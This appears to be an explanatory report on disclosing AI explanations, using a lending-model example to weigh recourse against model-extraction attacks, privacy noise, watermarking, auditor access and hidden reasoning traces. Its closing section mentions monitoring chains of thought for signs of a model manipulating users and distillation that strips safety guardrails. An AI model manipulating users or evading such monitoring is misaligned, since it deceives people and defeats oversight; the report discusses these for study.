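The 19-year-old who reads "income under 5K and age at most 20" may well conclude that her age counted against her. But if she reapplies at 21 with the same income, the lender will still refuse her. The argument about splitting the rule doesn't help her, because in the split model turning 21 only moves her from one refusal rule to the other.

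An added condition may do more harm if she can change it. If the explanation were "income under 5K and savings under 1K", she might spend a year saving and still be refused. Together, these conditions are enough for a refusal, but she needs to know which of them the refusal depends on.

The explanation works better for finding errors. It always includes the whole rule, so she would see the wrong figure if a document reader had misread her income. But it may mislead her again when she contests the decision. She could accuse the lender of age discrimination when the model does not use age, and the lender might have to reveal the real rule to defend itself.

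Zhong and colleagues say that Faithful Defense does not aim to provide recourse. They argue that applicants cannot change many of the features used in credit decisions, and that a lender does not know how hard it would be to change the others. They add that telling someone which change would work reveals that the model uses that feature. Still, they list improving one's situation among the benefits of their explanations, but an applicant would find that hard without knowing which of the listed facts matter.

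Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal. This technically covers the applicant who turns 21, but she is unlikely to read it that way. To avoid misleading people, a lender could use a clearer notice and tell them that some of the listed facts may have made no difference, and that changing them may not help. This would reveal almost nothing to a rival who already knew how the method worked.

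The lender could also avoid adding sensitive facts, such as age, or facts that people might go to great trouble to change. The method would then have fewer conditions to choose from, so its explanations would cover more people and reveal more.

Neither measure tells the applicant what to do, so the lender could add one target that it has checked against the model, such as "with an income of 6K and no other changes, we would have approved you". A rival would learn that the model uses income and that the threshold for this applicant is no higher than 6K. Revealing this seems acceptable in exchange for advice that works, at least when the model has many rules and one target reveals little of it. The lender could instead answer a specific question, such as whether she would qualify at 21, which reveals the decision for just one more case. Zhong and colleagues did not test their explanations on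 readers, so it is unclear how often people would misunderstand them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person's record. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, apply it to a whole series of explanations. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record, let M be the partly random procedure that produces the explanations, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

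Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0, and a particular explanation has a 10% chance of appearing when a borrower's record is in the data. Without her record, its chance must be between about 3.7% and 27%, so seeing the explanation reveals little about whether her record is in the data. With an ε of 10, the two chances could differ by a factor of about 22,000.

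Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, not the model. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) distinguishes data privacy, which conceals individuals' values, from model privacy, which protects what a company has learned from them. If a lender trained its lending model with differential privacy and then published all four of the model's numbers, the guarantee for past borrowers would still hold, but every rival would have the model. *SoK* points out that private training also does not protect a new applicant if someone works out her finances from her explanation, because her record was never in the training data.

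Patel and colleagues protect the data that a lender uses to compute explanations. Their method fits a simple linear model around each applicant, much as LIME does, and adds random noise at every step of the fitting. Attackers can combine several explanations, so each new one uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. To conserve this budget, the method reuses an earlier explanation if a new applicant is similar enough to a previous one. Otherwise it starts the fitting from a past explanation that already suits the new applicant fairly well. Once the budget runs out, late applicants get explanations built only from those already released, which are themselves approximations.

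A variant called boundary differential privacy does aim to protect the model. According to *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), it adds noise to outputs near the decision boundary, but a later attack defeated it when the service did not cache its answers. Caching means returning the same stored answer to a repeated query, which prevents attackers from averaging out the noise. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that attackers with many queries could still reach an extraction rate close to 90%. The variant is also a poor fit for lending, because the lender would decide borderline applications partly at random and might treat identical applicants differently.

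### What the noise costs

Differential privacy can make a model harder to copy in practice, even where it does not guarantee this. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues measured this effect in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025), using neural networks trained on two datasets, one of house prices and one of brain signals recorded with eyes open or closed. They added noise while training the model, the generator that produces its counterfactuals, or both. The generator came from *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). The table shows the effect on the housing data of adding noise only while training the generator.

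| | No noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the copy after 50 queries | 70% | 50% |
| Fidelity of the copy after 1,000 queries | 80% | 72% |
| Average rise in the probability of the desired outcome | 0.488 | 0.055 |
| Realism error of the counterfactuals (lower is better) | 0.113 | 1.116 |

The researchers had divided the houses at the median price, so guessing would give a fidelity of about 50%. The noise worked well against an attacker with 50 queries but much less well against one with 1,000. It also made the advice much less effective. If a model gave an applicant a 30% chance of approval, following a typical counterfactual without noise would raise it to about 79%, but following one with the most noise would raise it to only about 36%. She could follow the noisy advice exactly and the lender would still refuse her, so this method is a poor choice for a lender that has to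 give useful reasons.

Adding noise during training makes the model's predictions worse. The method limits how much any one record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise. On the brain-signal data, the highest noise level cut the model's accuracy from 94% to 85% and its recall, the share of positive cases it found, from 90% to 66%.

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested private training against membership inference, the attack that differential privacy is meant to limit, on the brain-signal data and a dataset for locating people indoors from Wi-Fi signals. Accuracy on the brain-signal data fell from 96% to 90% with an ε of 10, and to 82% with an ε of 1. On the Wi-Fi data, which has 529 features, it fell from 100% to 86% and 40% at the same ε values.

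Counterfactuals then undid much of the protection. On the brain-signal data with an ε of 3, the attack's recall was 27% without counterfactuals and 79% with them. With counterfactuals but no private training, recall was 77%, so the protected model was no safer. The privacy guarantee did not cover these counterfactuals, because it extends to an explanation only if the lender computes it from the protected model alone, and the explainer here also used the original training data. A lender that accepts lower accuracy in exchange for private training should check that its explanation tool does not read the same records without protection.

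The quality of the explanations fell much less here than in the 2025 experiment. On the brain-signal data, the average distance between an input and its counterfactual was nearly the same at every privacy level. But this only shows that the suggested changes stayed about as small. The researchers didn't test whether people could still use them, and left that to later studies.

### Noise and rounding without a guarantee

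A lender can also alter explanations without aiming for a formal guarantee, but the results depend heavily on the attack. *SoK* describes one test in which a simple change to the explanations of image models changed the accuracy of the attackers' copies by only 0.49 and 0.65 percentage points on two datasets. In another test, a combination of clipping, masking and noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The second result is promising for borrowers' privacy, but it doesn't show whether the same changes would hinder copying.

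Protecting one output can leave another exposed. *SoK* reports that a defence that altered only a model's confidence scores barely helped when the service also released feature attributions. Membership attacks that used the attributions still scored between 0.872 and 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Rounding is simple and fairly harmless for advice about a single feature. The applicant in the running example qualifies with a debt of 8.125 or less. If the lender rounds this down to 8, the advice still works, and she repays only 125 more. A rival who knows that the lender rounds down to whole thousands learns that the threshold is at least 8 and below 9. The lender must always round towards approval, since an applicant who reduced her debt only to 8.5 would score −0.3 and still be rejected. But rounding only slows the rival down, because each further letter narrows the range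 of formulas that fit.

Coarser explanations do not help if attackers can work out the missing detail themselves, as Magara and colleagues found for the numerical ranges in LIME explanations. On models with continuous features, their explanation-free attack, Cutpurse, achieved a fidelity 16.3 percentage points higher than Autolycus when the service withheld the ranges, and 7 points higher when Autolycus had them. These attackers could see probabilities, so a service that returns only approvals and refusals might be harder to copy.

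### Limits and checks on queries

An honest applicant rarely needs 1,000 explanations, so limiting requests is an obvious defence. A service can also look for suspicious patterns. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* describes a method that checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow the bell-shaped distribution typical of ordinary use. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* describes another, which continually estimates how much of the model a user could have extracted so far. The same paper criticises this second method for using a decision tree to stand in for models that may be much more complex, and for assuming that honest queries resemble the training data. If a lender with mostly older borrowers began to attract students, the monitor might treat them as attackers.

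These controls make an attack harder but do little against one that needs only a few letters or spreads its queries over many accounts. They also don't protect explanations that the lender has already issued and stored. For those, *SoK* recommends ordinary security measures such as encryption, restricted access, audit logs and deleting old reports.

A strict limit mostly harms applicants who want to compare several ways of qualifying. As a compromise, the lender could let each applicant choose the feature she wants advice about. Someone with a fixed salary could ask about debt, and the lender would reveal one point on the boundary instead of three.

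### Watermarks that help to prove copying

A watermark may help a model's owner prove that a rival copied the model, though it does not prevent the copying. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (Guo, Choudhury and colleagues, 2024) introduces CFMark, which adds a small change to every counterfactual. A rival's surrogate model trained on these counterfactuals should give slightly higher confidence to the altered versions than to the originals, which only the owner has.

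To choose the changes, CFMark simulates a rival training a model on the altered counterfactuals. It looks for changes that increase this difference in confidence while hardly affecting the original model's predictions. It also simulates a model trained without the counterfactuals and penalises changes that produce the same difference there. To check a suspect model, the owner submits both versions of many counterfactuals and tests statistically whether the model is more confident about the altered ones.

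Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,800 surrogate models, covering four datasets and three ways of generating counterfactuals. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a test flags every guilty model and no innocent one. The average was about 0.89, but it was 0.52 for one combination of credit data and generator. For comparison, flagging every model would have scored 0.80, because two thirds of them were guilty.

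Without the penalty for innocent models, CFMark wrongly flagged 48 out of 50 of them in one test, and with a strong enough penalty it flagged none. The watermark also survived attempts to remove it. Further training had almost no effect, and CFMark still caught more than 75% of guilty models after the researchers removed about 60% of those models' weights.

On average, the watermark left 1.3% fewer counterfactuals valid and moved them 1.6% farther from the original input. The effects were larger in some cases. For one generator on data about home-equity borrowers, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 100% to 94%, so about one applicant in 16 would have received advice that failed. A lender could avoid this by checking each altered counterfactual against the model before sending it.

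CFMark needs the suspect model's probabilities, but a rival lender that only approves or refuses people would not reveal them. It also detects only models trained on the watermarked counterfactuals. The "innocent" models in the tests were themselves copies, made from the original model's answers alone. A copy of a formula with four numbers is probably too simple to retain a trace of many small changes.

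Other researchers use explanations to watermark the model. A common way to watermark a model is to train it to give unusual predictions for a few secret inputs, but this interferes with its predictions. In 2024, Shao and colleagues proposed putting the watermark in the model's explanations instead. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) applies the idea to models of networks, such as networks of linked accounts.

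### Copying without explanations

Zhong and colleagues concede that no defence gives perfect protection against a large attack, because with enough queries an attacker can copy a model from its decisions alone. Copying a simple model takes few queries. A rival would need about 11 decisions to find each point on the lending model's boundary, and three suitably spread points determine the whole boundary. The rival could therefore find it after about 33 decisions, even if the lender never explained anything.

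The defences can still delay copying and make it harder. They help most when the model is complicated, when the lender retrains it often, or when each query requires a real application with documents. A lender with a four-number formula and an unchecked online calculator gains very little from making its explanations vague, and its applicants lose advice they could have used.

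## Giving different readers different levels of detail

If a lender gives everyone the same explanation, whatever it hides from a rival it also hides from the applicant. The lender can avoid this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. It might decide how much to give each reader by how much they can absorb, or by how much they should be trusted with.

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. A detailed record of the car's decisions could overwhelm her, but the engineers who investigate later need that record because they could not find the fault from a bare message about an obstacle.

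The amount of detail a reader can understand often differs from the amount she can be trusted with. The applicant in the running example could easily understand the lending formula, but the lender wants to keep it secret. An auditor may have permission to read every weight in a large neural network and still learn little from them. A reader is usually the best judge of how much detail she wants, but she can't decide how far others should trust her. If the lender shortens a letter to protect its model, it should tell the applicant that it has left something out, or she may think she has the full reasons.

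### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure means starting with a short explanation and adding detail when the reader asks for it. Designers of early word processors used the idea to hide advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed it for explanations in *Progressive Disclosure*, after two studies of the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. The E-meter used a linear model with a weight for each of 600 words. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word by its weight as the user typed.

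In the first study, 74 people used each version while writing about a recent emotional experience. They first watched both versions rate filler text in Latin, and on average expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 preferred the coloured version and 37 the plain gauge, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people said the colours distracted them, although scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload.

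Both versions ran the same model, but about a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge said they liked it because they wrongly believed it considered the whole text and not just single words. The colours also exposed mistakes. One participant expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the E-meter marked as unimportant, and they "couldn't get past that". Some users therefore preferred the plain gauge because it hid faults, which is a serious drawback if an explanation is meant to help people find errors.

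In the second study, researchers interviewed 12 students and could analyse 10 of the interviews. Half of the students saw coloured words while they typed. The others saw only the gauge until they had finished, and could then press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Some mistook correct details for errors. For example, the model treated "I" as slightly negative, which agrees with research linking the word to low mood, but students expected it to be neutral. One strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, but four students assumed that the gauge only compared the numbers of positive and negative words, so they thought it disagreed with the colours.

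One student pressed the button, saw the colours, and wanted to press it again to find out why the system worked that way. Springer and Whittaker suggest building explanations around such requests. The E-meter would first show only the rating. The first press would add a sentence on how the rating works, the second would show the most influential words, and later presses would show the remaining words, the source of the data and a description of the model.

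*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations given one at a time with explanations given together. Ten novices and ten experts used three methods, including SHAP, to examine a model. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but with ten people in each, the study could have detected only a large difference. Experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were. Novices gave higher ratings overall, though this difference was not statistically significant either. The study did not test the full sequence of explanations, and nothing important depended on the ratings. Someone who has just been refused a loan may want the details at once.

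### A simple rule with exceptions

Shorter explanations are easier to read and remember, but readers do not necessarily understand them better. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) reviews earlier research on this problem. People tend to find simple explanations more probable than ones with more clauses, so they may rely on a short explanation partly because it is short. Oversimplified explanations can also reduce trust, and many studies have found no measurable improvement in understanding from explanations of AI.

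Bo and colleagues propose teaching readers a simple rule first and then its exceptions, much as physics students learn Newton's mechanics before relativity. They tested the method on a model that predicts house prices from four features. An algorithm looks for the best place to split the houses into two groups using a single feature, which turned out to be a living area of 2,500 square feet. The larger group counts as typical and gets a base formula. The formula for the other group consists of the same weights plus increments. To fit both formulas, the algorithm minimises

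Σ (explanation's price − model's price)² + λ × Σ |increment|

The first sum keeps the explanation close to the model. The second penalizes every increment, so most of them shrink towards zero and the reader has fewer exceptions to remember. A larger λ gives a simpler but less accurate explanation. In one illustration, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the predicted price of a typical house, and a further $51,000 if the house is large.

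The table shows the average gap between the explanation's price and the model's price, in thousands of dollars.

| Explanation | All houses | Typical houses | Large houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula for every house | 68.4 | 54.3 | 107.0 |
| Base formula with exceptions | 53.8 | 41.3 | 87.7 |
| Two unrelated formulas | 48.5 | 35.1 | 85.1 |
| A new formula for each house (LIME) | 32.4 | 26.9 | 47.0 |

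The exceptions gave almost three quarters of the improvement that two unrelated formulas gave, with less to remember. But the explanation was still wrong by nearly $88,000 on average for large houses. In interviews with 14 students, most preferred explanations that varied with the type of house, and they thought the exceptions were easier to remember than two unrelated formulas. The researchers guided the students as they worked, so the interviews do not show how well people would predict prices on their own.

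The method could suit the more complicated lending model described earlier, which subtracts an extra 0.4 × max(debt − 0.5 × income, 0). The base rule is that each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.8 points. The exception is that each thousand of debt above half the applicant's income lowers it by another 0.4. The explanation is exact because the model itself works by a rule and an exception.

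### Explaining goals as well as inputs

Sometimes a reader needs a different kind of explanation instead of a longer one. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reactive explanations, which describe how a system responded to its immediate inputs, from disposition explanations, which also describe the goals, beliefs or memories behind the response. If a self-driving car has an accident, a reactive explanation might be that the car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, while a disposition explanation might be that it was staying in the right-hand lane because its exit was near.

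Dazeley and colleagues consider it fairly meaningless to ask about the motives of a simple predictor such as a regression, whose only goal is to make its prediction. The lending formula is such a predictor, so if the applicant asks why it favours people with savings, the useful answer is about the lender, which chose to predict repayment and decided how much risk to accept. Questions about motives matter more for systems that pursue several goals, since the same inputs can lead to different actions depending on which goal has priority.

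### When the short version misleads

A short explanation can leave out a lot and still be safe to use, but it misleads readers if acting on it gets them a worse result than acting on the full explanation would.

Suppose the lender with the extra penalty tells people only the base rule, that each thousand of debt costs 0.8 points. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 16 and savings of 5 scores −6.7. She calculates that she must reduce her debt to 7.625, although 8.125 would be enough. She gets the loan but repays 500 more than she had to. Another applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and savings of 30, scores 11. He calculates that he could owe up to 23.75 and still qualify. The real limit is 22.5, so if he borrows as much as the base rule seems to allow, the lender will refuse him.

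The lender can check for this by running the model on the changes that a short explanation would lead people to make. In the earlier notation, if the lender tells a person with features x that change a will be enough, f(x + a) must be an approval. The lender should also check changes that it does not recommend but a reader could reasonably infer, such as the second applicant's extra borrowing.

The lender should also test the explanation on readers. It could show them the short version, ask them to predict the model's decisions in new cases, and then ask whether anything in the full version seems to contradict the short one. Two levels can both be true and still appear to conflict, as the gauge and the colours did for four of the students. For instance, the original applicant's letter might give income, which has the largest SHAP value, as the main reason for her refusal, while a more detailed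 page advises her to repay debt. The lender should explain why the two differ.

### Disclosure according to trust

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that setting trust-based limits should not be left to the model's owner. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on behalf of others who cannot easily check the work. Cofone and Strandburg regard a private lender as partly an agent of the public, because it has duties to the public under anti-discrimination and consumer law. The lender knows how carefully it built the model, but the public sees only the decisions, so the lender can cite the fear of gaming or the need for trade secrecy to hide bias or careless work.

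They conclude that the law should require differentiated disclosure, in which different audiences receive different information about the same system. The lender can disclose in stages, first releasing harmless facts and then having to release more if these suggest a problem. It can also disclose only in part, for example by describing its data sources but not its weights. An independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that binds the parties to confidentiality can act as a mediator and examine the model on the public's behalf. The lender can also divide information by audience, giving applicants what they need to correct errors and auditors what they need to judge the design.

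### Error patterns as a trigger

Cofone and Strandburg use a model's error profile to decide when to demand more detail. The profile gives the model's rates of false positives and false negatives, overall and for each social group. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person it is about, so in lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay, and a false negative is a loan denied to someone who would have repaid.

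A single error rate can hide differences between groups. A model that is wrong about 10% of people overall could be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another. Two groups can also have the same error rate but different kinds of error. Suppose the lender makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in each group. In the first, it wrongly approves eight people and wrongly refuses two, and in the second these numbers are reversed. The mistakes mostly help the first group and harm the second. Cofone and Strandburg regard this as a strong sign of a principal-agent problem, and describe the errors of COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, in the same way.

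| Error profile | What it suggests | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | The owner probably designed the model with care | Usually full disclosure, or a limited version if there are trade secrets to protect |
| Many errors of both kinds | The owner probably invested too little | Broad disclosure |
| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | There may be a good reason, or the owner may be serving itself | The owner must justify the pattern, and disclose enough for others to judge |
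| A moderate number, unevenly spread between groups | Bias or neglect is likely | The owner must justify the difference, and disclose more if it cannot |

A lopsided profile can be justified. To avoid defaults, a cautious lender refuses many people who would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg think this may be right for some loans but not for student loans, because education also benefits people other than the borrower.

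The profile also helps to test an owner's excuses for secrecy. Gaming produces false positives, because people who should be refused get approved. If a model already makes many such errors, its owner cannot very convincingly claim that gaming is a major concern. The claim is more plausible for a model with few false positives and many false negatives, but disclosure would then also help many wrongly refused people correct the mistake.

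### What is safe to release

Cofone and Strandburg consider it low-risk to disclose a model's error profile and the distribution of its decisions across groups, because neither helps anyone game the model or copy it. They would require both disclosures for important decisions, along with statistics on how representative the training and test data are. Owners could usually release their data sources, the model's objective, its intended uses, and their plans for testing and monitoring it. A general statement that a model is "fair" reveals very little about whether it is, but redacted code is sometimes useful to experts.

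Publishing the lending model's error rates for a few broad groups would barely help a rival work out the four numbers. But publishing approval rates for every narrow band of income, debt and savings would show where the decision boundary lies. Figures for very small groups could also reveal facts about individual borrowers.

A bigger difficulty is that the lender doesn't know its full error profile. It can see which approved borrowers default, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an owner who can't produce even an estimate has failed a minimum standard, and that large differences in approval rates between groups should create a rebuttable presumption against the owner. Such differences are a reasonable basis for asking questions, but approval rates alone don't measure mistakes. If one group has lower incomes, the lending model will approve a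 smaller share of its members even if it predicts repayment equally well for everyone. To estimate false negatives, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, or find out whether refused applicants later repaid loans elsewhere.

### The case for secrecy

The main commercial argument for secrecy is that competitors could copy a model without having invested in it. If a lender spent years collecting records and improving its model, and a rival could then use the formula for free, the lender might not recover its costs, and fewer companies would develop good models. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this argument is strongest for accurate commercial models, but answer that owners can often recover their costs in other ways, such as through patents or by being first in the market. They see no commercial case for secrecy when a government builds a model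 with public money.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that secrecy protects decision systems for too long. Trade secrets normally lose their value once competitors work them out independently or by taking a product apart. Cofone and Strandburg think competitors can rarely do this with a decision system, because its decisions are scattered among many people and only the owner has the data. The extraction attacks described earlier suggest that their claim is too strong for small models such as the lending formula, though it is more convincing for complicated ones.

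Fear of gaming is better supported in some settings than in others. A tax authority that published exactly how it chooses returns to audit would help people cheat. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk only if the model imperfectly measures what it is supposed to measure, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is easy to make, and it improves their result without making them more deserving. All four conditions hold for the applicant who moves her debt to a relative for a week. They don't all hold for age, which she can't change, or for income if the lender checks payslips with her employer.

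Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret model is sometimes the best option, because a model that is accurate and hard to game may cost too much. They also note that better-off groups may be more able to exploit what an owner discloses. The Kenya experiment described earlier shows that gaming can be a real problem as well as an excuse for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal is a legal argument, and they do not test whether error profiles identify owners who act in bad faith. An honest lender with few records about one group could produce the same suspicious error pattern as a biased lender. That seems acceptable if the lender is then only asked for an explanation, but it would be harsh to make the lender publish its model straight away.

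Mediators can have conflicts of interest. An auditor who depends on the lender for future work, for example, has a reason to be lenient. Cofone and Strandburg recommend paying attention to how auditors are funded, and suggest that a group's representatives should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty to it.

### What auditors need to see

An auditor's access can range from submitting queries to reading the weights and training records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what each kind of access allows, mainly for large AI models.

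An auditor who can only query a model can observe what it does. If the answers include probabilities, the auditor needs fewer queries for a precise result and can calculate some standard measures of accuracy. An auditor who tests for dangerous abilities may need a version without safeguards, because the auditor can't tell from a refusal whether the model could do the task. With access to weights, activations and gradients, an auditor can use more powerful methods, including faster searches for inputs that make the model fail.

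Training data help an auditor interpret the results. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn by writing code in a specialised drawing language. This is less impressive if the training data included many drawings of animals in the same language. An auditor of a lender's model might find that the training data contained almost no records of young borrowers, which no number of queries would show directly.

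The auditor also has to know which version of a model it is testing. An owner could submit a careful version for the audit and use a more profitable one with customers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing else about the model. The owner would still have to prove that the identifier belonged to the version in use.

How much access auditors need depends on the model. Queries alone exposed the planted flaws in the clinical prediction models described earlier, so they probably reveal most of what a small lending model does too. Auditors of large language models have more reason to ask for access to internals, although the tools for reading these are still unreliable.

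### Mutual privacy

Owners have reasons to limit this access. Weights are expensive to produce, details of the design help competitors, and details of the safeguards can help people bypass them. Auditors also need to keep secrets, especially their test cases. If a lender learned which 200 invented applicants an auditor would submit, it could adjust the model to treat those 200 well. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems, may also contain information that would be harmful if leaked.

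Bucknall and colleagues define the problem using sets. Let P be the information that each party wants to keep private from the other, and R the information that each party requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P(owner) ∩ R(auditor) ≠ ∅ and P(auditor) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. The auditor might need the lender's model weights, while the lender might ask to see the auditor's test cases so that it can challenge an unfavourable result.

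In practice, the auditor is often less protected than the model's owner. Anyone who tests a model over the internet sends their questions to the owner's computers, where the owner could record them. For this reason, the organisers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully secret set. Bucknall and colleagues find that proposals for secure access rarely consider the auditor's privacy, and argue that an evaluation is difficult to trust fully without that privacy.

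### Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Bucknall and colleagues consider hardware and cryptography as possible solutions. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read the data inside. The lender would load its model into the enclave, the auditor would load the test cases, and both would agree on a program that released only the error rates. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. But both sides would have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, and researchers have extracted secrets from commercial enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing.

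A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender would first publish a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's four numbers without revealing them. It could then prove that each score came from those numbers. The lender would have to mix a long random number into the commitment, because a rival might be able to work out the formula from an ordinary fingerprint of it. If the rival knew that the weights had one decimal place and lay between −1 and 1, and that the constant was a whole number between −50 and 50, there would be fewer than a million possible formulas, and it could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match.

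Such a proof keeps the model secret but not the tests, because the lender has to see each test case to compute the score. Homomorphic encryption could hide the test cases too. The auditor would encrypt the invented applicants' figures, the lender would calculate with the encrypted figures, and only the auditor could read the results. Both methods are practical for a formula with four numbers, but for large neural networks they require far more computing than running the model.

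None of these methods hides what can be inferred from the results. If the auditor receives four exact scores for suitably different applicants, it can work out the whole lending formula, however well the calculation was protected. An enclave that released only error rates would prevent this, but then the auditor could not investigate individual cases. A proof shows that the lender ran the committed model on particular inputs, but not that the training records were accurate or that real applicants got their decisions from the same model.

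### A ladder for the lender

The lender could publish the original four-number model's objective, data sources and error rates for broad groups, which rivals could see too. It could then give each of four readers more detail than the one before.

| Reader | What the reader receives | What this leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The decision, the three figures used, the reasons in words, and a rounded target for one feature she chooses | Roughly one point on the decision boundary |
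| Caseworker | The same, plus the applicant's documents and a tool that shows whether corrected figures would lead to approval | The whole boundary, after about 33 well-chosen checks |
| Auditor | Error rates by group, proof of the model's version, training records without names, and the right to run secret tests | The whole formula, from four scores, and possibly facts about past borrowers |
| Engineer | The formula, the training code and records, and logs from the document reader and the model | Everything about the model, and personal data unless the lender removes it |

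The applicant can check the figures for mistakes. If she asks about debt, the letter tells her that she would have got the loan with a debt of 8 and no other changes. It should add that there are other ways to qualify. The limit of one feature per application matters. If a rival submitted her figures three times and asked about a different feature each time, the rounded targets would be an income of 37, a debt of 8 and savings of 16. With the weight of debt set at −0.8, the rival would estimate the weights of income and savings as 0.46 and 0.29, close to the true 0.5 and 0.3.

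The caseworker handles applicants' challenges to decisions. If an applicant points out that her payslip shows an income of 38, the caseworker can compare it with the document reader's figure of 30, enter the correct amount and see that the model approves her. The tool should not display exact scores, since four of them are enough to work out the formula. Caseworkers could still find the boundary through repeated checks, so the lender should log these checks and have staff sign confidentiality agreements.

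For a large neural network, it makes sense to let an auditor run queries first and see the weights only if something looks wrong. This would not protect the lending model if the queries returned scores, because the auditor could work out the weights from them. The lender then has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, or on an enclave that releases only summary results. Staged access makes more sense for the training records, because queries cannot reproduce them and they concern other people. The engineer needs the records too, but rarely needs to know whose they are.

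The auditor can also check that the levels agree by running the targets promised in a sample of letters through the version of the model in use. With a debt of 8, the applicant would score 0.1, so her letter passes. A target the lender had rounded the wrong way would fail.

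## Showing or hiding the reasoning of language models

The lender in the examples so far owns its model, so it can decide how much each reader sees. A lender that rents a large language model from another company can show readers only what that company provides. The most capable language models are now reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer. In this text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, a model might split a problem into steps, try one approach, find a mistake and start again.

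People naturally read a language model's reasoning as an explanation of its answer. Suppose the lender's document reader is a reasoning model, and the applicant's payslip shows gross pay of 38 and net pay of 30. The lender wants gross pay, but it gets 30 from the document reader. If the reasoning includes the sentence "she actually receives 30, so I will use that", an engineer can see what went wrong and tell the model to use gross pay.

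Rivals can use a language model's visible reasoning as training data. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. A student can disagree with its teacher on many questions and still be valuable if it has learned to solve harder problems, whereas someone who extracts a small predictive model wants a copy that makes the same decisions. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, write that distillation can also give malicious people a powerful model without the original's safety guardrails.

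### What the developers show

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and announced that users would see a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, for example to detect signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model can write out its reasoning freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to follow company policies or please users. It also did not want to show users reasoning without that training. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the chain of thought had disadvantages.

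The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look acceptable. It is a weaker reason to hide the reasoning, since a company could publish it without that training and add a warning. But users would complain about what they read, and the company would be under pressure to train the model to stop writing it.

Anthropic was more open at first. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 to contact their account team. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gave "preventing misuse" as the reason for the change, without further detail. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview left out even the summary unless a developer asked for it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended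 thinking*.

OpenAI moved slightly the other way. Its API for developers returned no reasoning from o1, but by 2025 developers could get reasoning summaries, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). By late 2026 the three companies had similar policies. The policies in the table come from the current developer guides of OpenAI and Google and from Anthropic's *Thinking*.

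| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Not available | No setting returns it | Not available |
| Summary | On request, and some models may require the developer's organisation to verify itself | On request for newer models | On request, including for free accounts |
| What developers pay for | The full reasoning | The full reasoning | The full reasoning |
| Reason for hiding the text | The three considerations from 2024 | "Preventing misuse" | None given |

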